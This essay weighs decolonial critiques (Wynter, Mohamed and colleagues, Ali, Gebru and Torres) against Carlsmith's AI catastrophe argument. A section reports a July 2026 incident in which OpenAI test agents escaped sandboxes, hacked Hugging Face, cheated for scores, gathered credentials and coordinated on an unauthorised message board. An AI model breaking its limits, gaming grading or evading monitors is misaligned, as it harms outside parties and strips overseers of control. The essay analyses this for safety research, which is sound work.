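# Do Decolonial Critiques Engage the Substance of AI Catastrophe Arguments?

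## Decolonial critics, AI safety writers and what counts as engaging an argument

The catastrophe argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is a chain of premises concluding that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Its best-known advocates write on AI safety, a field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems and has growing influence with policymakers and funders. Decolonial critics, who study how the effects of colonial rule persist in the present, object that the people giving these warnings represent a narrow group but claim to speak for everyone. Safety writers often reply that this objection is about the people who make the argument and does not refute it.

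That reply is fairer to some critics than to others. Judging it requires some familiarity with both bodies of writing and a way to distinguish kinds of objection.

### Coloniality and Man

Colonialism in the ordinary sense is rule over another people's territory, with the seizure of land, the exploitation of labour and direct control of institutions. Coloniality, a term from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, means the patterns of power, knowledge and racial ranking that outlast formal colonial rule. Quijano held that the ways colonial power had organised authority, the economy, gender and knowledge continued after the colonial governments left.

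School language is an example. A colony becomes independent, but its schools keep teaching in English because English still counts as the language of serious thought. The old ranking of languages, and of the people who speak them, continues even though no foreign power enforces it. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o called for an end to the privileged place of English in teaching and public discussion.

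Quijano put race at the center of his account and called it "the most efficient instrument of social domination invented in the last 500 years". The Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter quotes that line and builds on it in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003). Her subject is the Western bourgeois idea of a human being, which she calls Man and which "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". On her account, medieval Europe defined a person first of all as a Christian. Renaissance thinkers replaced the Christian with a rational subject of the state, and from the eighteenth century onwards their successors redefined that subject in biological terms. Each new definition depended on a contrast with people who failed to meet it. Europeans used Indigenous Americans and enslaved Africans as that contrast, describing them at first as irrational and later as less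 evolved.

She illustrates this with the sixteenth-century Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who described the difference between Spaniards and Indigenous Americans as almost one between "monkeys and men". He took people like himself as the standard of humanity and treated other people's differences from that standard as defects.

Wynter's essay is about five centuries of ideas of the human, and machines play no part in its argument. But when a writer warns that "humanity" is in danger, or asks that machines follow "human values", a reader of Wynter will want to know whether these terms cover the whole species or only Man. Wynter contrasts the well-being of Man with that of "the human species itself/ourselves", and she wants to secure the well-being of the species. Her position therefore gives a follower no reason to be indifferent to human extinction.

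### Decolonial theory comes to AI

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) brought these ideas to the people who build AI systems. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Marie-Therese Png at the University of Oxford. The paper is a decolonial critique in the sense used here because it traces practices to coloniality and judges them from the standpoint of colonised peoples. It sorts the harms of AI into three categories.

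Algorithmic oppression is the use of automated decisions to keep one group subordinate to another. Mohamed and colleagues cite as examples predictive policing in New Delhi, a biometric identity scheme in Kenya and an American tool for choosing patients for extra medical care. That tool estimated patients' needs from past spending on their care, so it turned away Black patients more often than white ones.

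Algorithmic exploitation covers "ghost work" (the labelling of training data by badly paid workers, many of them in formerly colonised countries) and the testing of unfinished systems on populations with weak legal protection. The authors report that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain, and that it planned to use them later in American and British elections. The dates fit that last claim better for Nigeria than for Kenya, which voted after the 2016 American election.

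Algorithmic dispossession is the concentration of power, assets or rights in the hands of a few. The examples come from policy. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because it did not represent their concerns. A review of AI ethics guidelines found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented among the bodies that wrote them. A third example is development projects in which outsiders decide what a poor country needs from AI.

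How much of this is specifically colonial is debatable, since firms look for cheap labour and lax rules everywhere, including in places that no empire ruled. The paper answers that low wages and weak labour law are often legacies of colonial rule, and it cites economic research linking present inequality to past colonial activity. That historical claim has to hold for each country separately.

No machine escapes human control in any of these cases. Mohamed and colleagues do mention the possibility when they discuss the Asilomar principles, guidelines for AI from a 2017 conference. The guidelines focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's. Mohamed and colleagues call both "critical issues", but object that the guidelines neglected whose values they represented and the fact that people in the conflict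 zones of developing countries are the first to feel such risks. Later, in a discussion of technical safety, they describe the gap between what designers want a system to do and what it does, and ask who has the authority to say what it should do.

They also direct some of this suspicion at their own school. They warn that decolonial theory can reduce the world to "West and the rest" and that its authors can fall into speaking for the oppressed. The second warning is close to the charge that decolonial critics bring against writers on catastrophe.

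The decolonial literature on AI has kept growing. In 2026 the journal *AI and Society* published *Colonial structures in AI*, a review of Latin American decolonial work on what AI does to marginalised communities, and *‘We can see a savage’*, a study of colonial imagery in generative AI by Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues. Zhang and Lu apply the scheme of oppression, exploitation and dispossession to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They object to treating alignment as adding up human preferences, because this assumes people formed their preferences on equal terms. Their work extends the decolonial literature to a subject that safety researchers regard as their own.

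### The safety writers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with present methods will escape control and cause human extinction. Joseph Carlsmith, Richard Ngo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell belong to the same line of work. The usual argument is that more capable systems will pursue long-term goals without supervision, that those goals will probably conflict with human interests, and that acquiring resources helps a system achieve almost any goal.

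Many researchers who use the word "safety" work on problems other than catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the second largest with the lack of ways to monitor a system. This work resembles aviation safety engineering. The review is biased towards such work, though, because its search ended in November 2023, used words such as "robust" that bring in a lot of ordinary engineering, and left out the online forums where much of the writing on catastrophe appears. It is good evidence that there is a large technical safety literature on topics other than extinction, but poor evidence of how many safety researchers privately worry about extinction. Even among researchers who did worry, the subject came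 late to technical work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says in its preface that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk at length.

AI safety researchers also disagree about what their field covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, so that work on bias and privacy belongs as much as work on takeover. They say that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but that the field often treats work on bias as marginal. Kirk-Giannini has also co-written a paper arguing that AI poses a catastrophic risk, so the criticism comes from within the field.

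The decolonial critics also have ties to the AI industry. Mohamed is now a Director for Research at Google DeepMind, according to the Royal Society's profile *Shakir Mohamed*. In December 2025, AAAI (2025), the main American learned society for AI, announced that he would receive its 2026 award for work that benefits humanity. GovAI, a research organisation for AI governance, lists Isaac as an affiliate on its page *William Isaac*.

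Such people are exceptions, at least in co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one side, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The gap is narrower by subject matter, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work containing keywords from both sides. "Ethics" here is also a much wider category than decolonial criticism, and co-authorship data do not show who has read whom. They do suggest that critics and safety writers seldom have to defend their claims to each other before publishing.

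### Four ways to object

The word "engage" is vague enough that either side can claim the other has failed to do it. A stricter test is based on how an objection affects an argument. Four imaginary critics might respond in the following ways to the claim that advanced AI systems could seize control and leave humanity permanently powerless.

| What the critic does | Invented objection |
|---|---|
| Denies a premise or an inference | "Machines that need people for electricity, chips and repairs could never take control from them." |
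| Disputes the weight of the conclusion | "Perhaps they could, but data workers are suffering now, and this fear takes the money that would help them." |
| Disputes the terms | "Colonial rule left many peoples powerless long ago, so your 'humanity' means those it has not happened to yet." |
| Explains the argument by its origins | "Rich men in California spread this story because it makes their products sound all-powerful." |

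The objection about electricity and chips is a premise-level critique, so if it is true, the argument fails. A critic can also grant that each premise is possible but deny that together they support the conclusion. If an argument has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of being true given the steps before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 3%. An objection that addresses a premise can still be wrong, and many such objections are bad.

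The objection about data workers disputes no claim about machines, but it can still be substantive, because writers on catastrophe rarely stop at saying that one could happen. They also argue that preventing it should be a priority, which requires a comparison with other uses of money and effort. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a grant would lower the chance of everyone alive dying by one in ten million. With eight billion people, that prevents 800 expected deaths, more than a health programme certain to save 300 lives. If the grant lowers the chance by only one in a hundred million, it prevents 80 expected deaths, and the health programme saves more. Two parties who agree entirely about AI can still disagree about how much the grant would lower the risk. They can also disagree about whether to count people not yet born, or whether a society owes repair to those it is harming now, whatever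 the calculation shows.

Roytburg and Miller describe the real counterpart of this objection, the Distraction Argument, which holds that attention to improbable disasters diverts talent and funding from harms that marginalised people already suffer. They take no position on it. The argument rests on the factual assumption that the two causes draw on the same limited pool of talent and funding, and critics must show this for the argument to be convincing.

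A dispute about terms is substantive when a word changes its meaning in the middle of an argument. Existential risk is usually defined to include both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Extinction means the same thing on any view of what a human being is, but judging that a future falls short of humanity's potential requires someone's idea of a good future. A critic who asks whose idea it is has identified a point where the argument needs another premise. Mohamed and colleagues raise this type of objection when they ask whose values the Asilomar principles represent. Safety writers also dispute terms among themselves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that their dispute over the phrase "AI safety" is more than verbal, because a field's boundaries determine which researchers count as experts and who takes part in public discussion.

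The remark about rich men in California is a genealogical critique, an attack on a belief based on its origins and the interests it serves. The best-known label in this style of criticism is TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres's acronym for a family of ideologies they see as behind the pursuit of AGI. A belief with a disreputable origin can still be true, and its origin matters mostly when readers have to take an expert's judgement on trust.

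One text can contain all of these kinds of objection, and an objection phrased as an insult may contain a better one. The sorting therefore applies to individual objections, and an author may deserve credit for one page but not the next.

A matching test for safety writers is whether they answered what the critic claimed or something weaker. "You are attacking the messenger" is a fair answer to a critic who infers that the catastrophe argument is false because its believers are wealthy, but it doesn't address a critic who asks whose values a machine would follow. Defending the premises likewise doesn't answer a critic who grants them but questions whether catastrophe should take priority. "Everyone would die" answers a critic who says that "humanity" leaves people out if the catastrophe in question is extinction, but not if it is a loss of power or potential. Roytburg and Miller report a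 complaint from the engineering side that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. That may be a reasonable objection to a proposed remedy, but it doesn't answer the claim that there is an injustice to remedy.

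## The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

Safety writers give different versions of the catastrophe argument, and some assume much more than others. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out one of the more cautious versions while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He does not assume that AI will suddenly start improving itself, that one machine will come to rule the world, or that machines will outdo people at everything. With two theses of Bostrom's written out separately, the argument has six premises:

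1. People will build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals.
2. Capability does not bring good goals with it (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most goals would give such a system a reason to gain resources and power (instrumental convergence).
4. Misalignment is hard to prevent and hard to detect.
5. Misaligned systems could take control of human affairs and keep it.
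6. The loss to humanity would be so great that even a modest probability of it matters.

### What the premises claim

Carlsmith defines the systems in premise 1 by three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They plan using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent what would follow from having more power, such as having more computers or stopping people who try to switch the system off. A program that plays Go plans ahead, but it lacks the third property because its model covers only the game. Firms have a reason to build systems with all three properties because many valuable tasks seem to need planning in the real world. Carlsmith allowed a one-in-five chance that this is wrong, since collections of specialised tools might do the same work without planning.

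Premises 2 and 3 use definitions from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of this skill could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a machine could be brilliant at planning and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom argues that this is possible because a search for the best plan can serve any goal.

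Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is logically possible, and that it does not imply designers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they choose. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. Neither claim gives the probability that a real system will have a bad goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for establishing the possibility and then writing as if they had shown it to be likely. Bostrom does say that a simple goal such as calculating digits of pi would probably be easier to build in than human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering. Premise 2 means only that we cannot assume a system will become benevolent because it is intelligent.

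Bostrom defines instrumental convergence as the thesis that certain intermediate goals help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He names five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. One of his examples is a system built to calculate digits of pi. It does not hate people or value its own survival, but it will produce more digits if it keeps running and gets more computers, and people might switch it off or need the electricity themselves. Giving a system a modest goal may not prevent this problem. A system told to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had really made 32.

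The thesis has exceptions. An agent that faces strong rivals, or that cannot easily use extra resources, may not find expansion worthwhile. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies only to agents whose goals extend into the future, so designers might try to build systems with short-term goals. Carlsmith lists limited time horizons among the reasons misaligned systems might never do enormous damage.

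Premise 4 concerns engineering and the firms that do it. Developers train current systems by selecting for measurable behaviour. They do not directly write the resulting objectives or fully understand them, so a system can do well in testing and still pursue something its developers did not intend. A capable system might behave well because it predicts that misbehaviour would prevent its release, though Carlsmith was unsure how common this would be. When one firm releases a doubtful system for profit, its competitors feel pressure to follow. Carlsmith still gave only a 40% probability to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, partly because training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent the problem. The premise does not settle the alignment target, meaning whose values or instructions a system ought to follow.

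For premise 5, Carlsmith compares humans with chimpanzees. No single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. Many competing AI systems could leave people in the same position if those systems drove most science and economic growth. They might gain power by earning or stealing money, hacking, or persuading or threatening people. They would face obstacles, since chip factories cost billions of dollars, experiments take time, and people would defend themselves with their own AI systems. Some safety writers also support this premise with historical conquests in which small forces took over large societies.

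Carlsmith's last premise is narrower than premise 6. He claims only that a permanent and unintended loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, and he does not compare work on this risk with work on other problems. The rest of premise 6 is a view about how to act under uncertainty. A 5% chance of extinction would mean 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, but this calculation does not cover a loss of control that left people alive.

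### How the probabilities multiply

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column below shows the running product.

| Carlsmith's premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning, strategically aware systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
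| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some that people deploy seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two rows together make up premise 1, and the third and fourth correspond to premise 4. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence have no rows because they are among Carlsmith's reasons for the figures in the third and fourth rows. Other writers divide the argument differently; *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, has separate entries for misalignment and for power-seeking.

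The 40% in the fifth row is the chance of full disempowerment in a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Lowering it to 10% and keeping every other figure gives an overall estimate of about 1.3%. Doubling only the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems gives about 10%. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

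He also lists ways the method can mislead. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so adding premises tends to push the product down. The conclusion could also come true even if one of the premises is false. In the other direction, he suspects that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he admits that the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. A genealogical critic could fairly use that admission against his numbers, but not against his premises.

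### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Carlsmith's 2021 description of existing AI systems as lacking either real planning or awareness of their wider situation no longer fits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company tested the hacking skills of several models in July 2026. The tests ran in isolated computer environments, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its products. AI agents, each working on its own test problem, got past the isolation, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their test problems, and no person had directed them to do this. They also broke the rules of the test by setting up a shared message board, which they used to divide up the work.

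This is good evidence for the planning part of premise 1. The agents pursued plans over several days and found security flaws the companies hadn't known about. Some turned from their own tasks to gather access and credentials that might help the group, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. But a successful break-in does not show that the agents outperformed the best human hackers, which Carlsmith's definition would require.

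The evidence on premise 4 is stronger for prevention than for detection. OpenAI names four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating for a higher score, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and taking on goals from other agents. The cheating and the communication had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. The training had reinforced the cheating, so developers had strengthened behaviour they did not want. The test added pressure because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but many kept going because they believed that the grading program also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in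 did not improve their scores.

An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what the earlier activity meant, and the tests resumed. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. But in its technical report, OpenAI (2026) maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident. Premise 4 is most worrying when a system hides its aims, whereas these agents left a long record of theirs by writing out much of their reasoning in words that investigators could later read.

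Most of this account comes from OpenAI, whose models did the damage. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents worked together on the message board. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). What we know about how the behaviour developed from May onwards therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own statements.

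The incident gives premise 5 little support. Agents gained administrator access to parts of both companies' systems, and they rebuilt their message board within days after a clean-up removed it. But people then stopped the tests and quarantined the main model. According to OpenAI, the events did not affect its customers' data. Controlling some servers for a few days is far less than controlling human affairs, and the agents were trying to get test answers. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on that company's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A takeover would need systems that kept gaining power while people with far greater resources than one security team tried to stop them.

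OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", Carlsmith's term for early, smaller failures. He expected such failures to prompt product recalls, laws and better training, which was one reason he doubted that misaligned systems would ever do a trillion dollars of damage. OpenAI did respond by tightening the isolation of its tests and delaying the training of its most advanced models. But Carlsmith also worried that developers might remove the misbehaviour they can see, while more capable systems get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. A single incident is consistent with both his expectation and his worry.

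### An objection to the inference

Incidents can make a premise more or less probable, but *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) challenges the argument's logic. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true under the right reading, but deny that an existential risk follows from them.

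Their reason is that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. Bostrom describes superintelligence as performance far beyond the human level in virtually all domains, which is general intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. An argument that depends on using one word in two senses is invalid.

Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, and a mind that greatly exceeds theirs should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go at a superhuman level without threatening anyone, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would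 have to realise that it cannot win once someone has switched it off. But Müller and Cannon argue that a program able to step back from the game that far should also be able to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary for safety writers to assume that it could realise the first but not the second.

The best reply is by the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could ask whether something is more important than Go, but it would have to judge the answer by the goal it already has. It would therefore ask whether giving up Go would lead to more wins at Go, and the answer would almost always be no. On this account, the program could understand every ethical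 argument that a person can and still not act on any of them, just as a fraudster can know why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

Häggström concedes that most of the reasoning in his reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He also concedes some circularity in assuming that a machine could have a fixed final goal. He doubts that all three conditions hold but cannot rule them out, so he treats them as lowering the risk without reducing it to zero. Even if they held, humans might not survive, because the true morality might not favour human survival.

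Carlsmith's version is less exposed to the objection than the one Müller and Cannon reconstruct. It relies very little on the word "intelligence" and does not need superintelligence, so premises 1 and 2 can refer to the same capacities. It is still unclear whether systems that plan well enough to seize power would also tend to reconsider what they want it for. The records of the Hugging Face incident offer a little evidence on this. One agent wrote that the attack on an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to its goal of finding a solution, and the intrusion went ahead. Noticing a rule was not enough to make the agents follow it. But they were far from superintelligent, and Müller and Cannon could answer that a better reasoner would have stopped.

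This is a premise-level critique, since it denies the step from premises to conclusion. Müller and Cannon still think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly, and that existential risk is worth investigating in case their own argument is mistaken.

### Race, culture and "humanity" in the premises

Race and culture do not appear in any of the six premises. Premises 1 to 3 are about what people will build and how goals, skill and power are related, and they do not depend on who counts as human. Premise 4 refers to people indirectly, because a misaligned system departs from what its developers or users intended, and developers and users are a small part of the species. Premise 5 concerns control of "human affairs", and premise 6 concerns a loss to "humanity".

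Carlsmith uses "human" broadly. He counts nations and corporations as human agents, though he adds that this does not make them harmless, and he leaves out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people. In his version, the catastrophe is nearly everyone losing power to machines. A shift of power from many people to a few does not count, however bad it may be. He also follows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, in which "humanity" would include any new kinds of moral agents that people might create. The definition deliberately leaves open how to measure the value of humanity's future.

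A premise that doesn't use the word "humanity" can still rest on assumptions that critics dispute. Müller and Cannon mention the complaint that central terms of the debate are value-laden but don't pursue it, and the term they examine is "intelligence". Bostrom uses "colonization" as a neutral technical word for a superintelligence's possible spread through space in search of resources, and he assumes that no intelligent beings already live there.

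## Critics who explain the argument by its origins

Müller and Cannon examine the logic of the catastrophe argument. Other critics ask where it came from, why some well-funded people in Europe and North America came to believe it, and what those people gain from it. Syed Mustafa Ali, of the Open University in Britain, traces the fear of AI to the colonial order and to Christian ideas about the end of the world. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to eugenics, the movement that tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children.

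### Ali on "White Crisis"

Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, builds on an argument he made in 2019. The earlier argument begins with the phrase "the world", by which Ali means the global order that Europeans began to build after Columbus's first voyage in 1492, with the West at its centre and everyone else at its edge. He holds that they built it by violence, on ideas about both race and religion, and that it persists as coloniality.

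Unlike most decolonial writers, he traces this order to well before 1492. He argues that the Crusades, which began in 1095, gave Christian Europe an identity as the enemy of Islam and a template for later conquests. Columbus hoped to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule, and he admired the prophecies of Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages. If "the world" is this order, then "the end of the world" can also mean the order's collapse. People who benefit from the order could experience that collapse as the end of everything, even though the planet and most of its inhabitants would carry on.

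Ali then introduces "White Crisis", his name for times when non-white people contest white dominance and people who count as white feel threatened. He draws on the geographer Alastair Bonnett's observation that such times recur. In late nineteenth- and early twentieth-century Britain, for example, writers lamented the decline of the white race when white supremacy was most openly part of public debate. Ali sees Brexit, the election of Donald Trump in 2016 and the growth of the far right as one response to a new White Crisis.

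Ali thinks transhumanism is another response. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to exceed present human limits. Wynter described colonial thought as drawing a line between the human and the subhuman. Once the people below that line win recognition as human, being human no longer confers any rank. Ali argues that whiteness then shifts from the human to the transhuman, so that the line separates the transhuman from the merely human, with much the same people on either side.

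In his view, talk of existential risk belongs to the same movement. It combines the fear of destruction by AI with the hope of a paradise built by AI, a pairing he also finds in Christian prophecy. He concludes that this talk is a strategy for preserving white dominance when it is challenged, though he allows that the strategy may be only rhetorical. He argues that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism and gives it urgency, but accepts that transhumanism has other causes. As evidence he cites the make-up of the community, which was overwhelmingly white, male and Western. One of his examples is a 2017 feature in the British edition of *Wired* about people protecting the Earth from existential threats, with a photograph of six people, all white Europeans.

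The demographic evidence is real, but it fits other explanations equally well. People who work near a technology are usually the first to worry about it, and in 2017 those working near advanced AI in the West were mostly white men. Ali's theory also does not easily explain the policies that some of the most frightened people support. If the fear served to move whiteness into machines, those who feel it should want the machines built. Yet Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, as Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*. Ali could reply, perhaps rightly, that a pause also leaves the same small group deciding when research resumes, but a theory that explains both the wish to build AI and the wish to stop it is hard to test.

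Ali says almost nothing about the argument's premises, such as orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of controlling AI systems. He leaves them out on principle, because he holds that we should judge the plausibility of apocalyptic AI through the political economy of race and religion, and he expressly sets aside philosophy, theology and science. He also criticises writers who dismiss AI catastrophe as a distraction, because they blame capitalism and leave out race. He suggests that the greater danger may be technology that makes some people more capable than others.

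This refusal is consistent, but he gives little support for it. He argues that fear of AI serves the powerful, which could be true whether or not the fear is justified. Political economy can help explain who gets a hearing and money, but not whether an AI system can escape from a test environment. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 regardless of whose interests the warnings about AI had served.

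### Ali's AI "god"

In the 2024 paper, the danger is AI itself. Ali starts from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist and Nazi party member, who defined the sovereign as whoever can decide on an exception to the law. Schmitt also held that modern ideas about the state are religious ideas in secular form, so that the all-powerful God became the all-powerful lawgiver. Ali calls this position above the law "the God-spot" and says its occupant does not have to be a state. His example from AI is the attempt at the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which he says the United States, China and other powerful states continue to thwart.

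Ali argues that whiteness is trying to occupy the God-spot by turning itself into AI. While other critics describe AI as a tool of white supremacy, he proposes that AI *is* white supremacy in a new form, and so he asks whether it could be decolonised at all.

Ali's account of what this AI "god" might do comes close to a forecast of catastrophe. He writes that, on some readings, people are positioning it to take over the surveillance and control of human beings, both to sort and to exterminate them. He disagrees with Dan McQuillan, who wrote *Resisting AI* and describes AI as a supercharged bureaucracy that worsens everyday cruelties, not as an apocalyptic technology. Ali ends with the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt against thinking machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. When "the machine" launches its crusades, he writes, "the wretched of the earth respond with jihād".

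This future has much in common with the one Carlsmith fears, because in both, machines hold power that most people cannot contest. It differs on premise 4, since Ali's catastrophe needs no misalignment and the machines do what powerful people want. Better methods of controlling AI would not prevent it and might even help bring it about.

But Ali's forecast needs something like premise 1. Machines cannot watch, sort and kill people on a large scale unless they are good enough at it, and whether they are is a technical question. Ali cannot consistently rule that question out when safety writers raise it and rely on an answer to it himself. He also describes no steps by which AI would come to hold this position, and he uses a novel as his closing illustration.

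### The TESCREAL lineage

Gebru and Torres published their paper on TESCREAL in 2024. The acronym covers seven movements, roughly in the order in which they appeared:

- Transhumanism favours using technology to enhance human beings.
- Extropianism looks forward to settling space and creating new kinds of "posthuman" minds.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
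- Cosmism is, in Brennan's words, "a near-synonym to extropianism".
- Rationalism is a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason and decide.
- Effective altruism tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Their paper is more about the drive to build AGI than the fear of it. In the abstract, they ask why so many organisations treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, and answer that the values behind the goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. As a result, they argue, the old eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.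 They recommend that researchers work on systems with defined tasks instead.

Part of the case concerns people such as the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading member of the British Eugenics Society, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in a second wave of eugenics, which aims to improve people through technology rather than through the selective breeding of the first wave.

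*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, written with Serena Oduro) also summarises the thesis that the bundle relies on the early eugenicists' conception of intelligence and IQ, and that most of its supporters dream of creating an artificial superintelligence. Silva and Oduro see a religious pattern as well, in which utopia and apocalypse belong together. In this pattern, a technology strong enough to make a paradise would also be able to destroy humanity, and the threat encourages believers to build it first.

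Torres also presents evidence about current attitudes. In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres discusses an old e-mail about race and intelligence that Bostrom sent to a mailing list and has since apologised for. In it, Bostrom wrote that he and other subscribers would appreciate "unabashed objectivity", but that it might work less well with people "out there". Torres called the e-mail shocking but not surprising.

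These kinds of evidence support different conclusions. Huxley's role shows where a word came from and which circles first used it. The e-mail is evidence about Bostrom at the time he wrote it, and it may be a reason to look harder at his later writing on human enhancement. Only the claim about intelligence could undermine a premise, since a faulty idea of intelligence might make superintelligence incoherent. But Carlsmith's version of the argument hardly uses the word "intelligence", and a person can think the systems he describes are possible without believing in IQ.

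Gebru and Torres also make an objection that does not depend on the argument's origins. They say that engineers can test a system by ordinary standards if it is built for a specific use, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety. This is close to the catastrophe argument's claim that misalignment is hard to detect. Like Yudkowsky, Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build AGI, but they object to what it is for and whom it harms, while he thinks it will kill everyone.

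Even people who find the critics' questions useful disagree about how far the lineage reaches. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of assumptions about AGI, starts from the lack of an agreed definition of AGI and warns that sceptics, Gebru and Torres among them, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Globaia's simplified guide to the TESCREAL paper cautions that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to them. This caution does not refute the thesis, since an ideology can shape a field's goals without most people in the field knowing its history, but it does make it unsafe to infer what an individual believes from the label.

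### From origins to blind spots

Silva and Oduro go further, arguing that safety researchers leave racism against Black people out of their subject because of the field's intellectual roots, and that this "is not an accident". They also stated some expectations in advance and tested them, which is unusual for a genealogical argument.

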